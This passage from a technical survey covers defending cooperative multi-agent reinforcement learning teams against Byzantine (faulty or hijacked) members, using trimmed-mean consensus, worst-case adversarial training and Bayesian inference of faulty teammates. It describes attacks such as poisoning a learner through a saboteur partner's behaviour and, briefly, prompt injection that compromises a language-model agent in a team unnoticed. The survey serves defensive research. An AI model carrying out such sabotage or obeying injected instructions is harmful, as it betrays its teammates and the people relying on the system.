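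They tested the attack with neural networks, which the proof doesn't cover. Five agents on a 6 × 6 grid each had to reach a target square without colliding. After 200 episodes of training, five loyal agents all reached their targets, but when one of the five was an adversary, only the adversary did.

This adversary is selfish rather than destructive, and the attack takes no skill. A robot with a broken receiver would have the same effect if it kept learning and transmitting.

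### Discarding the extremes

The usual defence replaces the average with a trimmed mean. If at most f agents are Byzantine, each agent

1. sorts the values it holds,
2. discards the f highest and the f lowest,
3. averages the rest.

In the example, f is 1 and the loyal agents' own average is 10. The result depends on the number that the fifth agent sends:

| Fifth agent sends | Values left after trimming | Trimmed mean | Ordinary mean |
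|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8, 9, 11 | 9.33 | 8 |
| 10.5 | 9, 10.5, 11 | 10.17 | 10.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 9, 11, 12 | 10.67 | 200,008 |

Whatever number the fifth agent sends, the trimmed mean stays between 9.33 and 10.67. The fifth agent also can't pull the others down further over repeated rounds. If it keeps sending 0, all four loyal agents hold 9.33 after the first round and stay there.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, explain why a false value that survives the trimming does limited harm. It can survive only if the agent has discarded a loyal value at each end, so it must lie between two loyal values. The 10.5 in the table, for instance, equals three eighths of 8 plus five eighths of 12. The trimmed mean is therefore always a weighted average of loyal values, although the attacker can influence the weights.

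A Byzantine agent may also send different values to different neighbours. If it sends 0 to two of the loyal agents and 1,000,000 to the other two, the first pair arrives at 9.33 and the second at 10.67. The loyal agents still disagree, but the spread between their values falls from 4 to 1.33. If the attacker does the same in the next round, the spread falls to 0.44.

### How well connected the network must be

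Trimming discards up to 2f values, most of which may come from loyal agents, so each agent needs enough neighbours that it can lose these values. *On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks* (Hairi, Fang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that every agent receives messages from every other agent and that there are at least 3f + 1 agents, the bound from the Byzantine generals problem.

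Wu and colleagues allow sparser networks but require more loyal neighbours. Each agent always keeps its own value and trims only its neighbours' values. The number it trims at each end must be at least the number of its Byzantine neighbours and less than a third of the number of its loyal ones, so an agent needs at least four loyal neighbours to withstand one Byzantine neighbour. The five-agent example falls short because each loyal agent has only three. The network must also be connected enough that, if all Byzantine agents are removed and each loyal agent loses as many further incoming links as it trims at one end, some remaining agent can still reach all the others.

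*Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) requires a network that is (2H + 1)-robust, where H is the largest number of Byzantine agents. For any two separate groups of agents in such a network, at least one group contains an agent that receives values from 2H + 1 or more agents outside its group. That agent can discard up to 2H values and still have at least one from outside. Without this condition, two groups could settle on different values and each discard the other's as outliers.

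With H = 1, the number needed is three. A fully connected network of five agents meets the condition. A ring of five fails because each agent has only two neighbors. A fully connected network of four also fails, because when it is split into two pairs, each agent has only two neighbors outside its own pair. The condition is therefore stricter than requiring 3f + 1 agents, which four agents would satisfy with f = 1.

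Under their conditions, Wu and colleagues prove that the loyal agents come to agree and that their estimates end up near the solution they would have found without an attack. The bound on the remaining error grows with the product of two quantities. One, δ², measures how much the loyal agents' rewards differ. The other measures how much the agents miss by trimming:

D = N/m − 1

N is the number of loyal agents, and m is the smallest number of values that any loyal agent averages after trimming. When all agents communicate with each other and one is Byzantine, D is 0.25 with five loyal agents and about 0.02 with fifty. Trimming therefore loses little in large, dense networks, though these networks require more communication.

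### Estimates with more than one parameter

In practice, a critic has many parameters. Figura and colleagues cite a result by Vaidya (2014) that exact agreement on all the parameters at once requires the number of reliable machines to grow in proportion to the number of Byzantine machines times the number of parameters. Most methods therefore trim each parameter separately, which leaves a weakness that Byzantine agents can exploit.

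Figura and colleagues demonstrate this with three loyal agents and two states, s = 0 and s = 1. Agent i receives the reward i − 4s, so the average is 2 in state 0 and −2 in state 1. The agents model the average reward as a constant plus a slope times s, and the correct parameters are 2 and −4. A Byzantine agent keeps sending 5 and −10. In simulation, the loyal agents trimmed both parameters but still estimated the average reward in state 0 to be above 3, which is more than any of them received in that state.

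The false constant is high, so trimming tends to remove the lowest loyal constant along with it, which raises the estimate. The false slope is low and lowers the estimated slope. Each parameter may stay within plausible limits even though the combination is wrong.

The remedy turns each neighbour's message into a single number before trimming. The agent calculates what prediction error in the current state would account for the difference between the neighbour's parameters and its own. It trims these implied errors, averages the rest and uses the result to update its own parameters. A Byzantine agent can still send any parameters it likes, but at each step they affect the update only through one number, which trimming can handle.

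For linear models, the loyal agents' policies provably converge to a neighbourhood of a local optimum for the loyal team, provided the Byzantine agents eventually stop changing their policies. Its size depends on how much the loyal agents' rewards differ. If they all receive the same reward, as in a Dec-POMDP, the error that false messages cause in the critic disappears in the limit.

The experiments again used five agents on a 6 × 6 grid, this time for 10,000 episodes of 20 steps, with five random seeds. They compared a version that trimmed nothing (H = 0) with one that trimmed a single value at each end (H = 1).

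| Fifth agent | H = 0 | H = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal | Near-optimal | Near-optimal |
| Greedy: sends its estimates but ignores everyone else's | Team serves the greedy agent | Team serves its own objective |
| Faulty: sends constant parameters | Poor | Resists the attack |
| Strategic: sends estimates trained on the negative of the team's reward | Team lowers its own return | Near-optimal |

The first row suggests that trimming does little harm when no agent is Byzantine. The proof doesn't directly apply to these teams, because they used neural networks with ordinary trimming in the hidden layers and the new method only in the last one. The proof also assumes that the attackers' policies stay fixed, but the defence still worked in the experiments, where the attackers kept changing theirs.

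### Loyal agents that look faulty

Trimming assumes that extreme values are suspect, but when agents have different rewards, a loyal agent's extreme values may be correct. Suppose a fleet of delivery robots learns a common value function and only one of them works on an icy ramp. That robot's low estimates for the ramp are correct, but its neighbours will discard them as outliers, and the fleet may never learn to avoid the ramp.

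Hairi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can fully solve this problem. Suppose five agents always receive rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 respectively, and one of them may be Byzantine. The goal is to learn the loyal agents' average reward.

- If agent 1 is Byzantine, the correct answer is (2 + 3 + 4 + 5)/4 = 3.5.
- If agent 5 is Byzantine, the correct answer is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.5.

Suppose the Byzantine agent behaves exactly as a loyal agent with its reward would. Agents 2, 3 and 4 then receive the same messages whether that agent is Byzantine or loyal, so they must reach the same answer in both cases, and it is wrong in at least one. The argument resembles the one about three generals, but here adding agents doesn't help, because the two correct answers differ by 1 for any number of agents with rewards numbered in this way. The argument also holds when every agent hears all the others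 and sees the full state.

A weaker goal is to use a weighted average of the loyal agents' rewards instead of an equal one. Hairi and colleagues show that even then, no algorithm can guarantee a positive weight for more agents than the number of loyal agents minus f. In a team of ten with two Byzantine members, an algorithm may have to give zero weight to two of the eight loyal agents.

Agents can also agree on poor value estimates. Hairi and colleagues tested several defences on ten simulated agents, two of them malicious, that had to spread out over a set of landmarks. One defence, Krum, adopts the one set of parameters closest to its nearest neighbours. Under all three attacks, the agents using Krum stayed close to one another, but their value estimates were poor. Trimming did best overall. Under an attack designed to defeat it, its error was comparable to that of ordinary averaging with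 no attackers. The theory behind trimming covers only critics with a single parameter, whereas the experiment used 40 features. Even in the single-parameter case, it guarantees only that the loyal agents will agree, and their shared estimate may never converge.

### Federated reinforcement learning

In federated reinforcement learning, agents work on a common task in separate environments and combine what they learn into one policy. For example, a hundred robots in a hundred warehouses might send policy updates to a server. Hairi and colleagues point out that one agent's actions don't affect the others' results in this setting. A faulty robot can disrupt its own warehouse, but it can affect the others only through its messages, so filtering those messages is a sufficient defence. An agent that reports to a server also can't send different messages to different neighbours.

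Fan, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, write that nobody had yet studied Byzantine resilience for federated reinforcement learning. Their failure model lets a fraction α of the agents behave arbitrarily, with α typically below one half. This limit makes sense when the server can judge agents only by the updates they send. If 50 robots send updates that fit one environment and 50 send updates that fit another, the server can't tell which half is loyal.

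The scheme fails if an attacker takes over the server. *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (2024) presents the first Byzantine fault-tolerant method that needs no server. The agents screen one another's updates and then run a Byzantine agreement protocol so that they all continue from the same policy. The paper bounds the number of samples the method needs, and in its experiments teams withstood several kinds of attack and learned faster as more agents took part. However, removing the server can lower the fraction of Byzantine agents that can be tolerated, because agreement with unsigned messages requires more than two thirds of the agents to be loyal.

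Research on such guarantees has continued with *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and, for Q-learning, *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (2026).

Differences between loyal agents can also make one look like an adversary during training. In *Multi-Task Federated Reinforcement Learning with Adversaries* (2021), the adversary alternates between an ordinary learning update and one that pushes the common policy away from the direction in which the other agents are moving it. The paper's defence greatly reduced the effect, but early in training it marked a loyal agent as a probable adversary. It later corrected the mistake, but a system that permanently expelled suspects would have lost that agent.

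The guarantees apply only partly to cooperative teams. They cover learning a policy that each agent will use alone, but not an agent that interferes with its teammates' work.

### Poisoning a team by example

According to Andam and colleagues, the usual aim of a training-time attack is to make an agent learn a policy that the attacker has chosen. A Byzantine teammate can do this through its behaviour alone, without sending false messages, as in *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

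Suppose that in a version of the matching game, matching on A earns 1 and matching on B earns 0.6. One agent is still learning, and the attacker controls its partner. If the partner plays B with probability q, the learner earns 1 − q on average from A and 0.6q from B. The learner therefore learns to play B if the partner plays B in more than 62.5% of training rounds. After training, the learner is paired with a loyal partner that always plays A, and it scores 0 because it still plays B.

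This attack has limits that direct tampering doesn't. If matching on B earned nothing, nothing the partner did could make B the better choice, whereas an attacker that could falsify rewards would only have to reward the learner for playing B.

Trimming offers no protection, because the learner's experience is real and every message about it is true. Figura and colleagues acknowledge that their loyal agents look for the best policy in an environment where the Byzantine agents are still acting, not the best policy without them. For example, a team that trains beside a robot that always blocks the left door will learn to use the right door, and may keep using it after someone repairs the robot.

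### False messages after training

Some teams also learn to communicate, and keep exchanging messages after training. Each agent learns to encode what it sees as a list of numbers and to act on the lists it receives. If every sender is honest during training, the receivers learn to rely on any message they get.

A defender could check messages by training a network to predict each agent's observation from those of the others, as Andam and colleagues do for their attack, and flagging messages that don't match the prediction. But a message is most valuable when it reports something no other agent has seen, and such a message is also the hardest to predict, so the defender might flag it even when it is true.

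The receiver can also choose its action by vote. It takes small groups of messages, works out which action it would choose from each group alone, and picks the most common one.

| Messages per group | Possible groups | Groups with no false message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 (80%) |
| 2 | 45 | 28 (62%) |
| 3 | 120 | 56 (47%) |

With groups of one or two, most votes use only honest messages, but with groups of three, more than half include a message from the attacker. Larger groups give the receiver more information for each decision, so keeping groups small for security weakens coordination. Most of the honest groups must also agree on an action, which they may not do if each sender has seen something different.

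Teams of language-model agents face a related threat. Sun and Wang's work concerns cooperative teams, including systems built from foundation models, and they give prompt injection as one way to compromise a member without the others noticing. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in the text that a model reads.

Some defences carry over to text better than others. Trimming discards the highest and lowest values, so it has no direct equivalent for paragraphs, which can't be sorted that way. Voting works if several agents answer the same question, but not if one agent writes code, another tests it and a third deploys it, because each agent does a different task.

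## Training against the worst case

Trimming and voting limit the damage from false messages, but they don't prepare a team for a member that acts harmfully. Designers can prepare the team by including such a member in training episodes, so that the loyal agents learn to work around it.

They usually treat this as a maximin problem. The designers first choose an uncertainty set U, which contains every kind of interference the team should withstand. For any joint policy π, an adversary picks the interference u in U that lowers the team's return the most. Training looks for the policy with the highest return after the adversary has chosen:

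max over π, min over u in U, of J(π, u)

If the only case in U is that nobody interferes, this is ordinary training. If U allows one team member to take any action at any time, the adversary is a Byzantine agent.

### What caution costs

In the matching game, tossing a coin every round guarantees half a point more on average than playing A until the first mismatch and tossing only after that, as long as the partner can't see the toss. An agent that follows a strict maximin rule therefore tosses from the start, although this gives up 50 points with a loyal partner.

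Planning for the worst case can lower a team's average reward, even in a single decision. Suppose a robot can lift a crate with a partner or do a smaller job alone. Lifting earns the team 10 if the partner helps and 0 if it doesn't, while the smaller job earns 3 either way. Maximin chooses the smaller job because its worst case is 3, compared with 0 for lifting. But if the partner fails to help with probability q, lifting earns 10(1 − q) on average, which is more than 3 whenever q is below 70%. With a partner that helps 99 times in 100, the maximin robot earns 3 when it could average 9.9.

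Mguni and colleagues criticize adversarial training in general because an adversary directly opposed to the team often makes it too cautious. This criticism is weaker when failure has severe consequences. If an unassisted lift lost 1,000 instead of earning 0, lifting would be worthwhile only when q was below about 0.7%. The criticism is also weaker when someone chooses which robot to hijack, because the average failure rate of all robots is then a poor estimate of this partner's.

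A less drastic remedy is to keep the maximin rule and shrink the uncertainty set. Suppose the robot makes the choice ten times and the partner can fail at most twice. Lifting every time guarantees 80, while working alone guarantees 30. Lifting still has the better guarantee if the partner can fail up to six times, and the two options tie if it can fail seven times.

A limit on the number of Byzantine agents can have the same effect. Suppose two loyal robots each have their own partner. The table shows the lowest total the team can earn.

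| Loyal robots' choice | At most one partner Byzantine | Both partners may be Byzantine |
|---|---|---|
| Both lift | 10 | 0 |
| One lifts, one works alone | 3 | 3 |
| Both work alone | 6 | 6 |

If at most one partner is Byzantine, the maximin choice is to lift. The excessive caution therefore comes largely from assuming too powerful an adversary. Limiting the adversary helps only if the limit is accurate. A robot that prepares for two failures in ten and encounters eight earns 20, less than it would have earned alone.

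### A small step towards the worst case

Finding the worst interference for a neural network is generally intractable, so training methods approximate it. M3DDPG, which Shihui Li and colleagues introduced in 2019, does this for MADDPG. Each agent assumes that all the others are working against it. Its objective, as *ROMAX* (2021) gives it, is

max over θᵢ, min over a₋ᵢ in B₋ᵢ, of Qᵢ(o, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ), with aᵢ = μᵢ(oᵢ)

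Here μᵢ is agent i's actor, θᵢ are the actor's parameters, a₋ᵢ are the other agents' actions, and B₋ᵢ is the set from which the adversary may choose them. M3DDPG replaces the search for the minimum with one small step:

1. The critic estimates the value of the joint action the agents would normally take.
2. For each other agent j, the algorithm calculates how the value changes with that agent's action and shifts the action in the direction that lowers it: âⱼ = aⱼ − α ∂Qᵢ/∂aⱼ.
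3. The algorithm adjusts agent i's actor to raise the value of its own action, given the shifted actions of the others.

Suppose two robots carry a beam at speeds x and y, and the value is 10 − (x − y)². At x = 1 and y = 0.8, the value is 9.96. Raising y would increase the value at a rate of 0.4, so with α = 0.5 the algorithm lowers y by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, to 0.6. The value falls to 9.84, and the first robot learns to slow down for a partner slower than its real partner.

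*New Challenges in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this as a locally linear approximation, in which the algorithm treats a curved value function as straight near the current actions. *ROMAX* points out that such a step may find only a locally bad case. Another action in the set may do much more harm, so the value M3DDPG finds is only an upper bound on the true minimum.

This is a serious weakness in cooperative tasks. If both robots already move at speed 1, the slope with respect to y is zero, so the algorithm doesn't shift y at all, even though a partner that reversed to −1 would lower the value to 6. The slope is also zero at any other smooth peak of the value function, and successful cooperative training moves the agents towards such peaks. An implementation can rescale the step so that it never vanishes, but it remains small. In the version of M3DDPG that *SAJA* adapts to a shared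 critic, the scale of the shift in the critic's training is 0.001.

*ROMAX* uses convex relaxation instead. This technique encloses the network's curved functions between simpler ones to calculate a lower bound on the critic's estimate across all actions in the set. Raising this lower bound is safer than raising an upper bound. But the guarantee applies to the critic's estimate, which may be wrong for actions that rarely occurred in training.

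M3DDPG prepares an agent in a team of five for four slightly hostile teammates, but a Byzantine failure may make one teammate entirely hostile. This fits the earlier finding that M3DDPG teams withstood small disturbances to every agent but not a large one to a single agent. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Policies* (2019) also reports that the method can be too pessimistic for fully cooperative tasks. Training with small steps therefore doesn't necessarily prevent excessive caution, and it leaves out the most harmful behaviour.

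### Sampled and evolved saboteurs

Another approach is to train the adversary as well. In 2017, Pinto and colleagues had one agent learn a task while an adversary learned to disrupt it. Phan and colleagues brought the idea closer to Byzantine failures in 2020 and 2021 by turning randomly sampled team members into adversaries during training.

Sampling also changes what the team maximises. If an adversary appears in a fraction q of the episodes, the loyal agents learn to maximise

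(1 − q) × return when all are loyal + q × return under attack

In the lifting example, a robot trained this way lifts as long as its partner is an adversary in fewer than 70% of episodes. The fraction of episodes with an adversary acts as a prior probability that a partner is an adversary, so the team will be too suspicious if designers set it too high and too trusting if they set it too low.

A team that trains against only one saboteur may learn a response that works only against that one. In the matching game, for example, an agent trained against a saboteur that always plays B can learn to open with A and switch permanently to B after a mismatch. This strategy scores 99 against that saboteur but 0 against one that plays B once and then A for the rest of the game.

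Later methods therefore use several attackers. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes two of them, RAP and ROMANCE. RAP trains an agent against a population of adversaries. ROMANCE, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023, evolves a population of attackers against a cooperative team by minimising

L = (average over attackers of L_opt) − α × L_div

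L_opt is lower when an attacker reduces the team's return more. L_div is higher when the attackers choose different actions, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their action probabilities. The weight α controls the trade-off between the two terms. Without L_div, every attacker could learn the same attack.

### When sabotage teaches the team nothing

A saboteur can also be too effective to train against. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) explains why this happens in cooperative tasks. In a contest, the adversary gains what its opponent loses, so it has to learn to play well. In a cooperative task, the agents share a reward, so the adversary can minimise its partner's reward simply by wrecking the task, which the paper calls self-sabotage.

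Their example resembles one round of the matching game in which the adversary has an extra move, E, that gives both players −1 whatever its partner does. An adversary that minimises the reward always plays E. Its partner then gets −1 for both A and B, so it has nothing to learn.

Agents can learn to sabotage even when the designers only want variety. One method, adversarial diversity, trains agents to score well with their own partners and badly with others, in the hope that they will discover different strategies. In Overcooked, a cooking game for two, the agents instead learned to stand in front of the plate dispenser when they met an unfamiliar partner. They scored 240 with their own partners and 1.25 with others.

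Lauffer and colleagues prevent this by requiring the adversary to be rational. Its policy πᵢ must be a best response to at least one policy that a partner might have:

maximise the adversary's objective, subject to πᵢ ∈ BR(π′) for some partner policy π′

BR(π′) is the set of policies that earn the most with π′. Move E earns −1 with every partner, so the constraint rules it out. Playing B remains possible because it is the best response to a partner that plays B. If the learner always plays A, a rational adversary can exploit it by playing B, so the learner does better by playing B some of the time. It ends up playing A and B half the time each, which guarantees an average of 0.5 against any rational partner.

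To enforce the constraint, their algorithm, rational policy gradient, gives the adversary a training partner called a manipulator. Each update has four steps:

1. A trial copy of the adversary practises with the manipulator and learns to earn more with it.
2. The algorithm pairs this copy with the learner that the adversary is supposed to challenge, and measures the learner's reward.
3. It changes the manipulator so that the adversary's next lesson would lower the learner's reward. To find this change, it calculates how the manipulator's behaviour affected what the copy learned in step 1.
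4. The real adversary then takes one learning step with the manipulator.

The adversary is always trained to earn reward, mostly with the manipulator. A small part of its training uses the partners it will later meet, so their behaviour isn't wholly unfamiliar. In the matching example, the adversary learns to play B with a manipulator that plays B, then fails with a learner that plays A. The designers discard the manipulator after training.

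When Lauffer and colleagues added this to adversarial diversity in the same Overcooked kitchen, agents scored 240 both with their own partners and with others. The algorithm also found a real weakness in an agent trained by playing with itself. That agent relied on its partner walking clockwise around the kitchen, and a partner that walked counterclockwise reduced the score from 240 to 4.6.

In another test, two agents that couldn't see each other's position earned a reward for collecting coins of the same colour. Lauffer and colleagues trained new adversaries against each finished agent. The last column gives results against a rational adversary, chosen so that some other partner could work well with it.

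| How the agent trained | Reward in training | Plain saboteur | Rational adversary | Rational adversary that others can work with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With itself | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial training with a manipulator | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| A manipulator and the adversary in the last column | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Ordinary adversarial training failed completely, while training with the manipulator produced agents that coped with unfamiliar partners. Every agent still scored 0 against the plain saboteur, which was unavoidable because the saboteur collected no coins and one agent can't make a matching pair alone.

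However, this constraint excludes the behaviour that matters most for Byzantine failures, since a hijacked robot need not be a good partner for anyone. Rational policy gradient protects against cooperative teammates that follow a different convention. In a larger team, four robots may be able to finish a job that a fifth is obstructing, so training against real sabotage can still be useful. The next two methods allow sabotage but limit how often it occurs or how many agents it affects.

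### MARTA: choosing when a member fails

MARTA, the method by Mguni and colleagues in which a Switcher picks the moment of failure, leaves the form of the failure to a separate Adversary. At each step, the team proposes a joint action and the Adversary proposes a faulty action for every agent. If the Switcher picks an agent, the Adversary's action replaces that agent's own. The team learns from the result, while the Switcher maximises the opposite of the team's reward minus a cost c for each malfunction:

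−E[Σ γᵗ (rₜ + c if an agent malfunctions at step t)]

The Adversary's actions are either random or the worst ones it can find. The Switcher learns to act only where a malfunction would lower the return by more than a threshold c. As c approaches 0, the Switcher can interfere everywhere, and the team becomes as cautious as in ordinary maximin training.

The cost c filters malfunctions by how much harm they do, regardless of how likely they are. If the robot in the lifting example always lifts, the team loses 10 for each ruined lift, so a Switcher would ruin every lift if c = 4 and none if c = 11. The budgeted version, in which the Switcher tracks how many malfunctions it has left, works more like the limit of two failures in ten.

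Mguni and colleagues prove that the game between the team and Switcher has a unique minimax value and that a form of Q-learning converges to it. They acknowledge that their proofs, which cover tabular and linear value functions, don't extend directly to deep networks.

They tested MARTA with deep networks in four environments: Traffic Junction, a foraging game, SimpleTag (where pursuers must coordinate to catch an evader) and SMACv2, a less predictable version of the StarCraft II battles. They added it to QMIX and to VDN, a simpler method that adds up the agents' value estimates. The table gives average returns under malfunctions, based on three training runs.

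| Task | QMIX | MARTA with QMIX | VDN | MARTA with VDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Junction | −54.2 | −48.2 | −40.1 | −24.9 |
| Foraging | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| SimpleTag | 395.3 | 479.8 | 346.8 | 420.3 |
| StarCraft, 3 Marines | 1.14 | 2.45 | 2.57 | 5.57 |
| StarCraft, 8 Marines | 4.18 | 4.57 | 5.08 | 5.58 |
| StarCraft, 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots | 4.87 | 6.08 | 6.05 | 7.31 |

MARTA did better in all 12 comparisons. The largest gain, 116.7% for VDN with three Marines, is one of the least certain, because the standard deviation of the VDN result (3.14) is larger than its average. If these returns use the benchmark's usual scale, which has a maximum of 20, even the improved StarCraft teams did poorly. The QMIX and VDN columns aren't directly comparable, because malfunctions were often more frequent in one than in the other.

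In SimpleTag, a Switcher that learned when to trigger malfunctions gave much better results than one that triggered them at random. In Traffic Junction, QMIX deteriorated quickly as malfunctions became more frequent, but MARTA with QMIX did not. MARTA with QMIX did learn more slowly there at first because of the extra practice with malfunctions.

The researchers also compared MARTA with two robust methods. In SimpleTag, MADDPG with MARTA outperformed M3DDPG. This is to be expected because the malfunctions replaced an agent's whole action, while M3DDPG prepares for small shifts in actions.

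The other comparison was with the Bayesian method of Li and colleagues, which assumes that the same agent is faulty throughout. The two methods performed about equally when one fixed agent malfunctioned in both training and testing. MARTA did better in all four environments when any agent could malfunction at any step during testing, which violates that assumption. MARTA therefore handles faults that move between agents better, but it remains unclear which method is better against a permanently hijacked robot.

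### Interaction-breaking training

Lee and colleagues train teams to keep working when their members can't coordinate. At the start of each episode, their method, IBAL, randomly splits the team into two groups. It then interferes in two ways.

The first is to hide the groups from each other. The method uses mutual information to estimate which numbers in an agent's observation reveal most about the other group's actions, and sets those numbers to zero. With some probability, it also replaces the smaller group's actions with ones as unrelated as possible to the other group's. In one StarCraft battle, this made a medical unit retreat when it should have been healing its allies.

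The interference grows with the team's ability. Whenever the team succeeds at least 80% of the time, the method multiplies the maximum probability of replacing actions by 1.1, up to a limit of 1. This keeps the adversary from being so strong that nobody learns. Further tests confirmed that more interference isn't always better. In the battle with two Stalkers and three Zealots, teams did best when the smaller group had at most one agent. Hiding too much of each observation also hurt learning.

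Lee and colleagues compared IBAL with plain QMIX and seven other training methods in six StarCraft II battles, using five training runs each. The other methods included ROMANCE and WALL, which trains a team against the Wolfpack attack. Another method was to train teams against FGSM, an attack that nudges every number in an observation to lower the agent's estimated value. The table shows the percentage of battles won with eight Marines on each side.

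| Training | No attack | Random | FGSM | ROMANCE's attackers | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 92.8 | 83.0 | 75.7 | 70.8 | 14.6 | 7.3 |
| Against FGSM | 98.0 | 90.7 | 96.5 | 86.4 | 41.7 | 10.4 |
| ROMANCE | 98.1 | 89.8 | 90.9 | 90.0 | 33.3 | 11.0 |
| WALL | 96.5 | 92.2 | 92.7 | 93.7 | 85.5 | 13.5 |
| IBAL | 99.3 | 94.5 | 95.6 | 97.6 | 79.0 | 88.4 |

Without an attack, none of these robust teams did worse than QMIX, so the table shows no sign of excessive caution. IBAL also did no worse than QMIX in the other five battles and in three from SMACv2, including one where it won 78% against QMIX's 61%. The lifting example shows that caution can hurt performance in principle, but it didn't in these battles with these limits on the attacks.

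IBAL also adds relatively little training time. It took 18% longer than QMIX on average, while ROMANCE and WALL took about twice as long as QMIX.

### Attacks that were missing from training

A defence that works against the attack it was trained on may not work against others. Lee and colleagues' comparison is useful because it tests several defences against the attacks used to train the others.

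Much of IBAL's lead comes from training against interaction-breaking attacks. Under those attacks, its win rate averaged 86% over the six battles, compared with 14% for WALL. Under random, FGSM and ROMANCE attacks, which neither had trained against, IBAL averaged 92% and WALL 89%. WALL did better than IBAL against its own Wolfpack attack in four of the six battles. ROMANCE had no such advantage against its own attackers, and IBAL won more often than ROMANCE did in all six battles.

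Stronger evidence for IBAL comes from a failure that none of the methods had trained against. Lee and colleagues disabled one randomly chosen unit, which then stood still for the rest of the battle. The table shows the percentage of battles won.

| Battle | QMIX | Best of the other seven methods | IBAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Marines | 0 | 3.1 | 25.0 |
| 3 Stalkers against 3 Zealots | 5.2 | 55.4 | 93.5 |
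| 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots | 0 | 8.3 | 81.7 |
| 8 Marines | 13.3 | 25.4 | 87.0 |
| 1 Colossus, 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots | 80.8 | 87.6 | 99.0 |
| 1 Medivac, 2 Marauders and 7 Marines | 51.0 | 81.2 | 92.7 |

Lee and colleagues chose some of IBAL's settings using results with a disabled unit, so the test wasn't entirely new to it. That tuning is unlikely to explain gaps this large. They more plausibly arose because the team had practised fighting without help from some of its members. With eight Marines, damaged units fell back while a healthier one held the front, and the survivors then concentrated their fire on one enemy.

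A disabled unit is a crash rather than a Byzantine failure. MARTA's tests come closer to one because the faulty agent may choose the worst action available. Which agent fails and how often differ between training and testing, but in both, the faulty agent acts either at random or by choosing the worst action according to the value estimates. Mguni and colleagues say they designed MARTA for malfunctions such as stuck motors, which they distinguish from teammates that mislead on purpose.

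Neither study reports results against the attack that cut QMIX's win rate to zero in Lin and colleagues' experiment, where a policy trained against the frozen team controlled one unit throughout the battle. That attack would be the most informative test of both methods, especially if the researchers trained a new attacker against each finished team, as Gleave and colleagues did with their retrained victim.

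## Inferring which teammate is faulty

Worst-case training prepares a team for a fault, but it doesn't by itself teach its members to identify which of them is faulty. An agent that could identify the faulty teammate would have less need to compromise between cooperation and caution, because it could follow the convention with teammates it trusts and guard against the one it doesn't. Li and colleagues build their method on this idea, using a branch of game theory about players who are unsure of one another's aims.

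### Harsanyi's types

If players don't know one another's goals, each has to guess what the others want, what they guess about his own goals, and so on. John Harsanyi avoided this regress by imagining that before play starts, chance, usually called nature, draws a type for each player from a known probability distribution. Each player sees only his own type, which determines what he wants or can do. Players can then use ordinary probability to reason about an opponent's goals, as they would about his cards after the deal.

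Li and colleagues' version for learning teams is the Bayesian Adversarial Robust Dec-POMDP, which adds hidden types and action overwrites to a Dec-POMDP. An episode runs as follows:

1. Nature draws the types θ = (θ¹, …, θᴺ), where 0 means loyal and 1 means Byzantine.
2. At each step, every agent chooses an action, and the attacker overwrites the action of any agent with type 1.
3. Each agent i adds its new observation to its history Hⁱ and updates its belief bⁱ, which is the probability it gives to each possible draw.

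The update follows Bayes' rule:

bⁱ(θ) = p(θ | Hⁱ), which is proportional to p(θ) × p(Hⁱ | θ)

The first factor is the prior. The second is the probability of the agent's history if θ is the true draw, and calculating it requires some idea of how a Byzantine agent behaves.

### Two ways to weigh the types

Let V_θ(s) be the team's expected return from state s when the types are θ. Li and colleagues distinguish two objectives.

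Ex ante: max over π(· | H) of E_{p(θ)} [ min over π̂(· | H, θ) of V_θ(s) ]

Ex interim: max over π(· | H, b) of E_{p(θ | H)} [ min over π̂(· | H, θ) of V_θ(s) ]

In both, the attacker's policy π̂ does as much harm as it can for each draw of types, and the team maximises an average over the draws. The ex ante objective weights them by the prior, and the ex interim objective weights them by the updated belief. (Game-theory textbooks usually use "ex interim" for the point at which a player has learned only his own type. Li and colleagues extend it to everything an agent has seen.)

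A solution is an equilibrium, in which neither the loyal agents nor the attacker can gain by changing policy. Li and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists for both objectives if the numbers of agents, states, observations and actions are finite, the set of types is compact (as any finite set is), and the agents use stationary policies, which don't change with time. They apply Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to the rule linking each policy to its best responses, and conclude that some policy is a best response to itself.

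The equilibrium may require agents to choose actions at random. An ordinary Dec-POMDP always has an optimal joint policy that is deterministic. But in the matching game, an agent that is certain its partner is an adversary does best to toss a coin, because an attacker can exploit any deterministic rule. Li and colleagues therefore advise against building their method on MADDPG, whose actors are deterministic.

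### Updating a belief in the matching game

During training, Li and colleagues include no adversary in half of the episodes and make each agent equally likely to be the adversary in the rest. In the matching game, this gives a prior of 1/2 for no adversary and 1/4 for each agent. A loyal agent knows its own type, so it can rule out one of the two quarters. The probability that its partner is faulty is then

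(1/4) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 1/3

In a team of N, the same calculation gives each teammate a probability of 1/(2N − 1), or about 14% in a team of four.

Suppose the agent chooses once, using this prior, and plays A with probability p (at least one half) in every round. It averages p per round with a loyal partner and 1 − p with an adversary:

(2/3)p + (1/3)(1 − p) = 1/3 + p/3

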